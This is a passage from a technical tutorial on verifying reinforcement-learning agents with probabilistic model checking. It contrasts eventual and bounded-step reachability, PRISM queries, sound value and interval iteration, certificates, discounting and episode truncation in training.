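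The curve never falls, because an agent that arrives within k steps also arrives within k + 1. The rise from k to k + 1 is the probability of arriving on exactly step k + 1. For the ten-move agent, the largest rise is 0.236, from 11 steps to 12, so step 12 is the most likely time of arrival. The curve also gives the shortest deadline that the agent meets with a required probability, which is 16 steps for 95% and 18 for 99%.

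Agents can differ greatly even when their values at 100 steps are similar. We can compare the ten-move agent with two others. The risky agent reaches its goal in exactly ten steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls into a trap. The slow agent reaches its goal with probability 0.0228 on each step until it arrives.

| Agent | Within 12 steps | Within 100 steps | Within 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
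| Ten-move | 0.558 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Risky | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Slow | 0.242 | 0.900 | 0.990 |

The risky agent and the slow agent are equally likely to reach the goal within 100 steps. But most of the slow agent's failures would become successes with a longer deadline, while the risky agent's failures are permanent. The ten-move agent is more likely than the risky one to reach the goal within 100 steps but less likely to reach it within 12, so a single deadline isn't enough to tell which of them is faster or more reliable.

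The probability of reaching the goal can rise in jumps as the step limit increases. Parker's course uses a method by Knuth and Yao for imitating a six-sided die with a fair coin. Three tosses produce a number with probability 3/4. Otherwise the method needs two more tosses, which again produce a number with probability 3/4, and so on. The probability of finishing is 0 within two tosses, 0.75 within three or four, and 0.9375 within five or six. Parker asks how likely the method is to need more than four tosses, and the answer is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Raising the limit from three tosses to four doesn't change the probability of failure, but raising it to five reduces that probability by three quarters.

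### What the number depends on

The probability depends on where the agent starts. With a limit of 12 steps, the agent in the example reaches the goal with probability 0.927 from eight moves away, 0.558 from ten and 0.069 from twelve. If it starts eight moves away in half its runs and twelve in the other half, the probability is 0.498, which is lower than when it always starts ten moves away, although the average distance is the same.

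The recursion computes the value for every state at once, but PRISM normally reports it only for the model's initial state. If there are several initial states, it reports the range of their values. A filter selects other states or combines them. For example,

```
filter(min, P=? [ F<=12 "goal" ], "start")
```

returns the lowest value among the states that carry the label "start". An average would show how the agent does over a typical mix of starts, but it could hide a starting position from which the agent nearly always arrives late.

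The exact transition probabilities matter too, unlike for P≥1 [F goal]. The ten-move agent almost surely reaches its goal for any success probability above zero. Its chance of arriving within 12 steps is 0.253 if each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, 0.558 for 0.8 and 0.889 for 0.9. A limit of 100 steps leaves so much slack that the result is close to one in all three cases. Much less reliable moves do show up at that limit:

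| Probability that an attempt succeeds | Probability of arriving within 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.549 |
| 0.05 | 0.028 |

For this agent to have a value of about 0.1, as the grid-world agent did, only about one attempt in sixteen could succeed.

Finally, the probability depends on what the model counts as a step, as in the Orchard game. If the modeler splits each of the ten-move agent's attempts into two transitions, a limit of 12 steps allows only six attempts, too few for ten moves, so the probability of arriving in time drops from 0.558 to 0. To account for this, Katoen, in *Verifying Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, sets the bound for a protocol that elects a leader in rounds by multiplying the number of rounds by the number of steps in each.

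PRISM accepts both `F<=12` and `F<12`, but `F<12` allows only 11 steps. For the ten-move agent, PRISM returns a probability of 0.558 with `F<=12` and 0.322 with `F<12`.

### Soft and hard deadlines

The formula P≥0.95 [F≤100 goal] sets a soft deadline by requiring the agent to reach the goal within 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. The ten-move agent easily meets this requirement. With a limit of 15 steps it would fail, because its probability of reaching the goal in time would be 0.939, but with 16 it would pass. Whoever writes the requirement chooses the threshold, based on how serious a late arrival would be.

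Katoen states a similar requirement for leader election, that the protocol elects a leader within k steps with probability at least 0.8. He lists it beside the property that the protocol almost surely elects a leader eventually. Both are useful because a protocol could satisfy either one and violate the other.

A soft deadline can also start to run partway through a path. Lecture slides from PRISM give the example

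send → P≥0.95 [true U≤10 deliver],

which means that if the system sends a message, it delivers that message within ten steps with probability at least 0.95. The ten steps count from the state in which the system sends the message. For an agent, the same form could require a robot to reach its charger within 100 steps of a low-battery warning, whenever the warning comes.

With a threshold of one, the formula becomes the hard deadline P≥1 [F≤100 goal], which depends only on the graph. Every prefix of 100 steps has a positive probability, so a single one that misses the goal makes the formula false. A program can find the states that meet the deadline without using any transition probabilities:

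1. Start with the set of goal states.
2. Add every state whose possible next states are all in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has run 100 times or adds nothing new.

After k repetitions the set contains exactly the states from which every path reaches the goal in k steps or fewer. The procedure uses the same recursion as before, but checks that all successors are in the set instead of taking their weighted average.

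For the ten-move agent, the set never grows. Even the state one move from the goal can lead back to itself, so step 2 cannot add it. The hard deadline therefore fails at 100 steps and would still fail at a million. On one path that violates it, the agent stays in place for the first 91 steps, leaving nine steps for ten moves. If every attempt succeeded, the agent would always reach the goal on step ten and meet any hard deadline of ten steps or more.

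As with P≥1 [F goal], comparing a computed probability with one is unreliable. The exact probability for the ten-move agent is only about 6 · 10⁻⁵³ below one, and ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits, too few to distinguish it from one.

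## How far apart the two answers can lie

The ten-move agent reaches its goal with probability 1, and its probability of reaching it within 100 steps is so close to 1 that the two answers are practically the same. For other agents, the two answers can differ by as much as 1. If an agent walks down a corridor and always reaches the goal after exactly 101 steps, its probability of eventually reaching the goal is 1, but its probability of reaching it within 100 steps is 0.

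### Which statements imply which

Let xₖ be the probability that the agent reaches the goal within k steps of the start, and x the probability that it ever does. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, write F goal as the union of the events F≤0 goal, F≤1 goal, F≤2 goal and so on, each of which contains the one before it. This is why xₖ never falls as k grows and tends to x:

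x₀ ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ …, with limit x.

A bounded probability is therefore a lower bound on the eventual one. An agent that arrives within 100 steps with probability 0.99 arrives eventually with probability at least 0.99, but not necessarily with probability one. The runs that miss the deadline are either late or lost for good:

1 − x₁₀₀ = Pr(100 < T < ∞) + Pr(T = ∞).

A run that doesn't reach the goal within 100 steps either reaches it later or never does. P≥1 [F goal] is true exactly when the probability of never reaching it is zero, however likely the agent is to reach it late. P=? [F≤100 goal] determines the sum of these two probabilities, but not how much of it comes from each.

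| Result | Eventual probability | Probability within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| P≥1 [F goal] is true | 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| P≥1 [F goal] is false | below 1 | below 1 |
| P=? [F≤100 goal] is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P=? [F≤100 goal] is 0.99 | from 0.99 to 1 | 0.99 |
| P=? [F≤100 goal] is 0.1 | from 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 |
| P=? [F≤100 goal] is 0 | from 0 to 1 | 0 |

In a chain with at most 101 states, the shortest route to the goal, if there is one, takes at most 100 steps. A value of 0 in the last row then means that no route exists and the eventual probability is also 0. This doesn't apply to the corridor, which has 102 states.

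Almost-sure reachability means that xₖ tends to 1, so for any required probability below 1, the agent will meet the requirement if the step limit is large enough. But the limit needed depends on the chain and can be arbitrarily large. An agent that has a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the goal at each step needs about 4.6 billion steps to get there with probability 0.99.

### Two agents

At each step, agent A reaches its goal with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays where it is, so its probability of arriving within k steps is 1 − 0.999ᵏ. Agent B makes a single move, which leads to the goal with probability 0.99 and into a trap with probability 0.01.

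| Step limit | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.99 |
| 4,602 | 0.98999 | 0.99 |
| 4,603 | 0.990001 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.99 |
| none | 1 | 0.99 |

A satisfies P≥1 [F goal] and B does not, so someone who checks only this property will accept A and reject B. Someone who requires P≥0.95 [F≤100 goal] will accept B and reject A. A training objective that discounts later rewards also favours B, unless the discounting is extremely weak.

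A overtakes B at 4,603 steps, which takes less than eight minutes for a controller that decides ten times a second and more than twelve years for one that decides once a day. Most users would probably prefer to wait for A in the first case, but in the second, A's certainty of arriving is worth very little.

### A bound on late arrivals

On a finite chain, the size of the chain and its smallest transition probability limit how late an agent can be. Suppose P≥1 [F goal] holds in a chain with n states, and let p be the smallest transition probability above zero. The proof of the almost-sure reachability theorem used q, the probability of the least likely of the shortest routes to the goal. Each of these routes has fewer than n steps, so q is at least pⁿ. The proof's argument about missing the goal in m periods in a row then gives

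Pr(T > mn) ≤ (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ.

Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, prove a sharper version for MDPs, and they checked the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Their version uses distances in place of the number of states. For a chain in which no state is more than d steps from the goal, it becomes

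Pr(T > md) ≤ (1 − pᵈ)ᵐ.

For agent A, d is 1 and p is 0.001, so the sharper bound is 0.999ᵐ, which is exactly the probability that A takes more than m steps. The much weaker version with n = 2 guarantees a 0.99 probability of arrival only after about 9.2 million steps.

Even the sharper bound is usually very loose. For the ten-move agent, d = 10 and p = 0.2, the probability that an attempt fails. The bound guarantees arrival with probability 0.99 within about 450 million steps, but 18 are enough. For a limit of 100 steps, it guarantees arrival with a probability of only about one in a million. The bound is so loose here because it assigns probability 0.2 to every step of the route, although a successful move has probability 0.8. With the route's actual probability, 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, the same argument gives 410 steps instead of 450 million.

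### Waits that grow exponentially

Some chains are as slow as the bound suggests. Suppose a robot must take 20 successful steps in a row to climb a slope, each step succeeds with probability 1/2, and any slip sends it back to the bottom. The chain has 21 states, one for each number of consecutive successes from 0 to 20.

Let Eᵣ be the average number of steps that the agent needs for r successes in a row. It first needs r − 1 in a row and then makes one more attempt. Half the time this attempt fails and the agent has to start again, so

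Eᵣ = Eᵣ₋₁ + 1 + ½·Eᵣ, which gives Eᵣ = 2·Eᵣ₋₁ + 2.

Starting from E₀ = 0, the next values are 2, 6 and 14, and in general Eᵣ = 2ʳ⁺¹ − 2. For 20 successes, the average is 2,097,150 steps. Each additional success adds one state to the chain and roughly doubles that average.

Only about 4 runs in 100,000 finish within 100 steps. The winning streak can begin with the first attempt, which has probability 1/2²⁰, or it can follow a failure and begin with any attempt from 2 to 81. Each of these 80 later starts has probability 1/2²¹, so the total is about 41/2²⁰ ≈ 0.00004. The agent still satisfies P≥1 [F goal]. It would also do so if each attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, because the graph of the chain would be the same, but the average wait would then be only 72 steps.

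For this chain, the sharper bound on the average wait is 20 · 2²⁰, or about 21 million steps, only ten times the true value. So no bound that uses just the size of the chain and its smallest probability can avoid exponential growth. Similarly, Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* that the usual iterative method for computing eventual reachability probabilities can need a number of passes exponential in the number of states, even for simple Markov chains.

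### One eventually, 0.1 within 100 steps

The grid-world agent of Nouwou Mindom and colleagues reaches its goal with probability 1, but does so within 100 steps with probability 0.1. So the agent cannot enter a state on the way from which the goal is unreachable, and nine runs in ten take more than 100 steps. How much longer they take depends on the chain's transition probabilities.

If the agent had the same chance of arriving at every step, that chance would be about 0.00105, because 0.99895¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9. The average run would then take about 950 steps. But at least two other kinds of chain give the same pair of results. In both, the agent takes a ten-step route with probability 0.1. Otherwise, it takes a 101-step route in the first chain, and in the second it enters a region where its chance of reaching the goal is one in a million per step.

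| Chain | Average steps | Steps for half the runs | Steps for 99% of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance at every step | 950 | 658 | 4,371 |
| Two fixed routes | 92 | 101 | 101 |
| Short route or long wandering | 900,000 | 588,000 | 4.5 million |

The two results together set a minimum for the average number of steps, but no maximum. Nine runs in ten take at least 101 steps, so the average is at least 0.9 · 101 = 90.9.

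The average in the table is the expected hitting time, E[T]. A checker can compute it from a system of equations much like the one for probabilities. If h(s) is the expected number of steps from state s, then h(s) = 0 in the goal, and elsewhere

h(s) = 1 + Σ P(s, s′)·h(s′).

For agent A this gives h = 1 + 0.999h, so h = 1,000. For agent B the expected hitting time is infinite, because one run in a hundred never arrives. In PRISM, a user gives each step a reward of one under a name such as "steps" and then enters

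```
R{"steps"}=? [ F "goal" ]
```

PRISM returns infinity for the expected time to reach the goal whenever the probability of reaching it is below one. Its developers describe this as a design choice, since time would normally keep accumulating on a path that never reaches the goal.

On a finite chain, the expected hitting time is finite exactly when P≥1 [F goal] is true, because the tail bound keeps it below n/pⁿ. On an infinite chain, it can be infinite even when the agent reaches the goal with probability one. An example is a random walk that steps up or down with equal probability and has its goal at state 0. Let h be the expected number of steps to come down one level. From state 1, the walk takes one step, and half the time it then has to come down two levels, so h = 1 + ½·2h = 1 + h, which no finite number satisfies.

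A small expected hitting time, E[T], guarantees a high probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps. The probability of taking more than 100 steps is at most E[T]/101, because every such run takes at least 101 steps. An agent with an expected hitting time of 5 therefore arrives within 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. For an expected hitting time of 950, the bound is greater than 1, so it gives no guarantee.

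The last two columns of the table are quantiles, the shortest deadlines that the agent meets with a required probability r. A program can read them off the curve over k. It should compute the eventual probability first, because if r is higher than that, the curve never reaches r. Agent A has a median of 693 steps and a 99% quantile of 4,603. Agent B's are both 1, and B has no 99.9% quantile. B's average number of steps is infinite, as it is for an agent that never moves, so the quantiles describe B better.

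### An iteration that stops too early

Because the eventual probability is a limit, a program can also report a bounded probability in its place. According to *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018), PRISM and the model checker Storm compute eventual probabilities by value iteration by default. This method repeats the passes used for bounded probabilities and usually stops when the values change by less than some ε between passes. The result is then the probability of reaching the goal within a step limit that the user did not choose.

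The agent that needs 20 successes in a row is an extreme case. In each pass j from 1 to 20, only the state with j successes still to go changes value, rising from 0 to 1/2ʲ. In pass 20, the start state's value rises by 0.00000095. If ε is 0.000001, this rise is smaller than ε, so the program stops and returns 0.00000095 for an event that has probability one.

A checker that runs the graph searches first avoids this error and returns 1 without iterating. But the searches are not enough for states whose probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

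Value iteration can still stop too early, as it does for agent C. At each step, this agent reaches the goal with probability 0.00003, falls into a trap with probability 0.00001, and otherwise stays where it is. It is three times as likely to reach the goal as the trap, so its probability of eventually reaching the goal is 0.75. With ε = 0.000001, value iteration stops after about 85,000 passes and returns 0.725. Someone who requires P≥0.74 [F goal] would therefore wrongly reject the agent.

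Quatmann and Katoen found an error of almost the same size in practice. They ran PRISM and Storm on a small MDP whose correct maximum probability is 0.75, with ε set to 10⁻⁶, and both tools returned 0.7248. With ε = 10⁻⁸ the result was 0.7497, still off by about 30,000 times ε.

The stopping rule fails because the value can change very little in one pass while still being far from its limit. Agent C moves so rarely that the error is about 25,000 times the latest change. A program could instead use the tail bound to calculate in advance how many passes it needs. But Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that such a bound is far too pessimistic for most models. They add that popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about a decade ago.

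### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration solves the problem by approaching the answer from above as well as from below. Two groups discovered it independently, Haddad and Monmege being one and Brázdil and colleagues the other. On a Markov chain it works like this:

1. Use the graph searches to find the traps, and keep their values at 0 and the goal's value at 1 throughout.
2. Start a lower sequence with 0 in all other states and an upper sequence with 1 in all other states.
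3. Apply the same recursion to both sequences until they differ by less than the required precision.

After k passes, the lower value is the probability of reaching the goal within k steps. The upper value is one minus the probability of entering a trap within k steps, since an agent not yet in a trap may still succeed. The probability of eventually reaching the goal lies between the two. The distance between them is the probability that the agent has reached neither the goal nor a trap after k steps. On a finite chain, this distance tends to zero as k grows.

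For agent C, the interval after 85,000 passes runs from 0.725 to 0.758, so the program continues. It needs about 328,000 passes before the interval is narrower than 0.000002, so that its midpoint is correct to within 0.000001. Quatmann and Katoen report about 300,000 iterations for their example, in both PRISM and Storm.

By the same reasoning, two ordinary queries with a limit of 100 steps give bounds on the probability of eventually reaching the goal. Agent B reaches the goal within 100 steps with probability 0.99 and a trap with probability 0.01, so its eventual probability is exactly 0.99. For agent A the two queries give 0.095 and 0, so its eventual probability could be anywhere from 0.095 to 1. The graph searches show that it is 1.

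Step 1 is necessary because a trap leads only to traps. If the upper sequence started at 1 in those states, every pass would average ones and return 1 again, so the sequence would never come down to the true probability. In an MDP, the same thing can happen in any set of states where some policy can stay forever, so checkers remove or merge such sets before they iterate.

Later methods are designed to need fewer passes. Quatmann and Katoen split the eventual probability into the probability of arriving within k steps and that of arriving later. An agent still under way after k steps is in some undecided state, and the results so far bound its probability of reaching the goal from there. Agent C has only one undecided state, so after a single pass both bounds equal the share of decided runs that reached the goal, 0.00003/0.00004 = 0.75. On their benchmarks, the average speedup was about 20%.

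Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, iterate only from below, use the result to guess an upper bound, and then prove that the guess is correct. For agent C, suppose the guess is 0.751. One pass turns it into

0.00003 + 0.99996 · 0.751 = 0.75099996,

which is no higher than the guess. This is enough to prove that 0.751 is an upper bound. The lower sequence starts below the guess, and a pass applied to smaller values never gives a larger result, so the sequence can never rise above it. In their 2025 paper on guessing, Chatterjee and colleagues guess the values of selected states and verify the guesses while solving the rest of the chain. For Markov chains, this brings the number of passes below exponential growth.

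Expected hitting times also need lower and upper bounds, but the upper bound can't start from a fixed number, as it can from 1 for probabilities. The tail bound can provide a starting value, although a very large one.

### Verified programs and certificates

A sound method can still fail when implemented. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration lacks a detail that matters on only one of 78 benchmark models. They also found that one tool's interval iteration for expected rewards never converges on some inputs. Rounding can also make a computed lower bound slightly too high.

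Their remedy is an interval iteration program with a machine-checked proof that covers everything from the mathematics to the low-level code. The program always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the true probability stays between them. They built it into the model checker mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmark instances with between one million and 100 million states. It converged on all of them and was about as fast as the unverified versions. The proof does not yet cover how mcsta prepares the model, including the graph analysis that the method depends on.

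In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) verify the result instead of the program that computed it. Their version of Storm returns a certificate, a list of numbers that a much simpler program can check. For an upper bound, the checker recomputes each listed value once and confirms that none rises, as with the guess of 0.751.

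For a lower bound, no value may fall during a pass. For agent C, one pass turns 0.749 into 0.74900004, so 0.749 meets this condition. A trap wrongly given the value 1 would also meet it, so the certificate also gives each state a number that stands for its distance from the goal. Outside the goal, this number must be at least one more than the smallest number among the possible next states, and it must be finite for any state with a positive lower bound. A trap with a positive lower bound cannot meet both requirements. The delivery robot's pit, for example, leads only to itself, so its number would have to be at least one more than itself, which is impossible for a finite number.

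The experiments tested an exact method and one based on interval iteration. At least one of the two solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates, which the checker rejected. Controlled rounding made invalid certificates much rarer. With the exact method, producing a certificate usually at most doubled the running time, and the independent check roughly doubled the total again. Computations on models with more than ten million states usually timed out.

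*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) offers an alternative by adapting Farkas certificates, which come from linear programming, to cover every state of a model. For lower bounds on maximal probabilities, these certificates need no separate list of distances.

All these proofs start from a model already in the computer's memory. In the work by Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, for instance, the step that builds the MDP from its description in PRISM's language is still unverified.

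## Choosing and training a policy with and without a deadline

The agents in the examples so far each had a fixed policy. When someone still has to choose the policy, P≥1 [F goal] and P=? [F≤100 goal] become objectives, and they can favour different policies in the same MDP. A small example is enough to show this. An agent stands in a state called start and has two actions:

| Action | Reaches the goal | Ends in a trap | Stays at the start |
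|---|---|---|---|
| caution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| gamble | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The goal and the trap are both absorbing.

### Every policy or some policy

An MDP satisfies P≥1 [F goal] exactly when every policy reaches the goal with probability 1. The example MDP fails this property because the minimum probability over policies is 0.5, which comes from the policy of gambling at once, even though the maximum is 1.

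Someone looking for a good policy usually wants to know whether the maximum probability of reaching the goal is 1, meaning that at least one policy reaches it almost surely. PCTL can express this indirectly, by negating P<1 [F goal]. Like P≥1 [F goal], that formula must hold under every policy to be true, so its negation is true when some policy reaches the goal with probability one. In the example, both formulas are false at the start, which could not happen on a Markov chain.

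Forejt and colleagues give graph algorithms for both questions. With the goal absorbing, the search for states where every policy succeeds works like this:

1. Find the states from which some policy avoids the goal forever.
2. Remove these states, and then every state with an action that can lead to a removed state. Repeat until nothing changes.

To find the states where some policy succeeds, the algorithm discards actions as well as states:

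1. Find the states from which the remaining actions can lead to the goal.
2. Discard all other states, together with every action that can lead to one of them. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.

In the example, the second algorithm discards the trap and then the gamble. The cautious action remains and can still lead to the goal, so the start stays in the set. As on a Markov chain, the result depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities.

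For the maximum probability x(s) in the other states, the weighted average from the Markov chain becomes a maximum over actions:

x(s) = maxₐ Σ Tr(s, a)(s′) · x(s′).

The equation for the minimum probability uses min instead of max. In both cases, some memoryless, deterministic policy is optimal. Without a deadline, an agent that returns to a state has the same prospects as on its first visit, so an action that was best then is still best.

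Choosing an action with the maximum value in each state may not produce a policy that reaches the goal. Forejt and colleagues show this by adding to the start state of their four-state example an action called wait, which leaves the system where it is. The maximum probability of finishing the task is 1 in every state, so waiting has the same value as going, even though a policy that always waits never finishes.

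Policy iteration avoids this mistake. It starts with any memoryless policy, computes its probabilities, and changes an action only if the change strictly improves the result. In the four-state example, suppose the first policy chooses wait, safe and stop. The system then finishes with probability 0 from the start and 0.3 from the ready state. The first round replaces wait with go and safe with risk, which raises both probabilities to 0.5. The second round switches risk back to safe and replaces stop with reset, after which the system finishes almost surely from every state.

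### Gambling on the last step

With a deadline, the agent's prospects in a state also depend on how many steps it has left. If xₖ(s) is now the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps, then outside the goal

xₖ(s) = maxₐ Σ Tr(s, a)(s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′),

with x₀(s) = 0. The maximum is taken anew for each k, so the best action can change from one step to the next. At the start of the gamble example, caution is worth 0.1 + 0.9·xₖ₋₁ and the gamble is always worth 0.5.

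| Steps left | Value of caution | Value of the gamble | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | gamble |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.5 | caution |
| 3 | 0.595 | 0.5 | caution |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.5 | caution |
| 10 | 0.806 | 0.5 | caution |

With ten steps, the best policy is therefore to be cautious for the first nine and gamble on the last if the agent is still at the start. This policy succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁹ · 0.5 = 0.806, compared with 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651 for a policy that is always cautious.

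The policy with the best chance of reaching the goal within ten steps ends in the trap with probability 0.194. Its probability of eventually reaching the goal is also 0.806, because the gamble always ends in either the goal or the trap. It therefore violates P≥1 [F goal]. A policy that is always cautious satisfies this property, because it reaches the goal almost surely when there is no deadline, but it is less likely to arrive within ten steps.

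A longer deadline makes the difference smaller. With a deadline of k steps, the final gamble adds 0.4 · 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ to the probability of success, which is 0.155 for ten steps and about 0.00001 for 100. Even with 100 steps, the best policy for the deadline gambles on the last step, and its chain can reach the trap.

A memoryless policy cannot wait until the last step to gamble, because it chooses the same way on every step. Randomness helps only a little. The best memoryless policy for ten steps gambles with a probability of about 3.5% on each step and succeeds with probability 0.655. `Pmax=? [F<=10 "goal"]` returns 0.806, the maximum over all policies, including those that count steps. A trained agent that observes only its position cannot achieve this optimum. To check an agent that does count steps, the modeler must include the number of steps left in the state.

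Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a driving task with a similar choice. A car in a slow queue is nine slots from its exit. At each step, it advances with probability 0.5 if it stays in the queue. If it tries to overtake, it advances with probability 0.8 but crashes with probability 0.1. With exactly nine steps left, the car must advance on every step, so always overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.134 and always staying in the queue with probability 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002. With no deadline, staying in the queue reaches the exit with probability one, while always overtaking reaches it with probability about 0.35, assuming the car keeps its place when it neither advances nor crashes.

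Agents were trained on this task with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to adapt its overtaking to the time and distance left. Agents without this input could learn only a fixed mix of the two actions for each position, and the mix they learned varied with the random seed.

### What a discounted reward measures

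When the transition probabilities are unknown, a developer usually gives the agent rewards and lets it learn from experience. Most algorithms maximize a discounted sum, in which a reward received after t steps counts γᵗ times its value, for a discount factor γ below one. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal and nothing otherwise. Its expected discounted reward is then

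E[γᵀ] = Σ γᵏ · Pr(T = k),

where runs that never reach the goal contribute zero. This is a third quantity, different from both the eventual probability and the bounded one.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, discounted by a factor of γ for each step taken. For agent A, which reaches its goal with probability 0.001 on each step, the expected discounted reward is 0.001γ / (1 − 0.999γ). For agent B, which makes a single move that succeeds with probability 0.99, it is 0.99γ.

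| γ | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0901 | 0.9801 |
| 0.999 | 0.4997 | 0.9890 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9091 | 0.9899 |
| 0.99999 | 0.9901 | 0.9900 |

A has a higher discounted return than B only when γ exceeds about 0.99999. An agent trained with γ = 0.99, a common setting, would learn B's behaviour if it had to choose between the two.

Discounting works like a deadline at a random time. Suppose a clock stops the agent after each step with probability 1 − γ. The agent is still running after T steps with probability γᵀ, so E[γᵀ] is the probability that it reaches the goal before the clock stops it. With γ = 0.99 the clock runs for 100 steps on average, which is why A's score of 0.090 is close to its 0.095 probability of arriving within 100 steps.

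Discounting only roughly resembles a fixed deadline. An agent that always arrives on step 100 is certain to meet a 100-step deadline, but its discounted value at γ = 0.99 is 0.366. An agent that arrives on step 10 half the time and otherwise never arrives has a discounted value of 0.452. Training with this reward would favor the second agent, although it meets the deadline with a probability of only 0.5.

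As γ approaches one, E[γᵀ] approaches the probability of eventually reaching the goal. A finite MDP has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so some γ is high enough that the one with the highest expected discounted reward is also the most likely to eventually reach the goal. But how high γ has to be depends on the transition probabilities, which the developer does not know.

A better-designed reward cannot remove this dependence. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted reward fixed in advance makes the right policy optimal for every choice of transition probabilities. Their proof uses an MDP with two actions. One leads directly to the goal with probability p, and the other leads to a waiting state that the agent leaves for the goal with probability q on each step.

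If q is zero, the agent can never leave the waiting state, so a correct reward must favour the direct action by some margin when that action is certain to succeed. If q is instead tiny but positive and the direct action very occasionally fails, waiting becomes the better choice because it leads to the goal almost surely. But the discounted rewards hardly change, because the agent probably stays in the waiting state for a long time and later rewards are discounted to almost nothing. The reward therefore still favours the direct action. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the agent's whole history.

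An average reward avoids this problem. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on every step after it first reaches the goal. Over a long run, its average reward per step tends to 1 if it ever reaches the goal, however late, and to 0 if it doesn't, so the expected long-run average equals the probability of eventually reaching the goal. To give this reward, the training program has to track whether the agent has visited the goal, which Alur and colleagues do with a small automaton called a reward machine. They also show that the approach does not extend directly to repeated reachability. No single reward machine that reads only the labels gives the right optimal policies for G F goal in every MDP, because an agent can visit the goal infinitely often but so rarely that its average reward is low.

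To train for P=? [F≤100 goal], a developer can end each episode after 100 steps, give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and set γ to 1. The expected total reward then equals the probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps. As in the gamble example, the agent also needs access to the number of steps left.

### Time limits in training

Developers often cut off training episodes even when the task has no deadline. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues, for example, did so after 100 steps. Frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience, but an algorithm then has to distinguish between termination, when an event in the environment ends the task, such as the agent reaching the goal or crashing, and truncation, when the training program stops the episode.

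The difference matters for algorithms that learn the value v(s) of a state from the estimated value of the next one. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, such an algorithm moves its estimate for s towards the target

r + γ·v(s′).

Bootstrapping means including v(s′), the estimated value of the next state s′, in the training target along with the reward r. After a termination there is no future to estimate, so the target is just r. After a truncation, the agent could have continued from s′ if the program hadn't stopped the episode, and whether v(s′) belongs in the target depends on whether the time limit is part of the task.

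We can work out the effect for agent A, with γ = 1, a reward of 1 at the goal and episodes of at most 100 steps. An average episode lasts 95.2 steps, and 90.5% of episodes end in a truncation, so a truncation follows about 0.95% of all steps. If the algorithm treats truncations as terminations, the estimate settles where

v = 0.001 + 0.9895·v,

which gives v = 0.095, the probability of arriving within 100 steps. If it bootstraps at truncations, the estimate settles where v = 0.001 + 0.999·v, which gives v = 1, the probability of arriving eventually. So for this agent, the handling of truncations alone decides which of the two properties the algorithm learns to predict.

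Pardo and colleagues found in 2017 that reinforcement learning research and its popular benchmarks largely overlooked the role of the remaining time. They recommended giving the agent the remaining time if the limit is part of the task, and bootstrapping at truncations if it is not. If neither is done, episodes end for no reason the agent can observe, and the same state sometimes appears terminal and sometimes does not.

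One of their experiments used a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. The agent that was given the remaining time as input learned to go to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise to stay put. The agent that bootstrapped at truncations headed for the larger reward, which is the right choice if time is unlimited. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time.

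They also trained a simulated robot called Hopper, which is rewarded for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps and the remaining time as an input, it learned to dive forward at the end, and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. When trained with episodes of only 200 steps and bootstrapping at truncations, it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Like the gamble on the last step, the dive helps only because nothing after the deadline counts.

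### What learning can guarantee

Choosing the right objective doesn't determine how much experience an agent needs before its policy is reliable. Researchers often ask for a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After a finite number of samples, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible value. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the algorithm doesn't know them.

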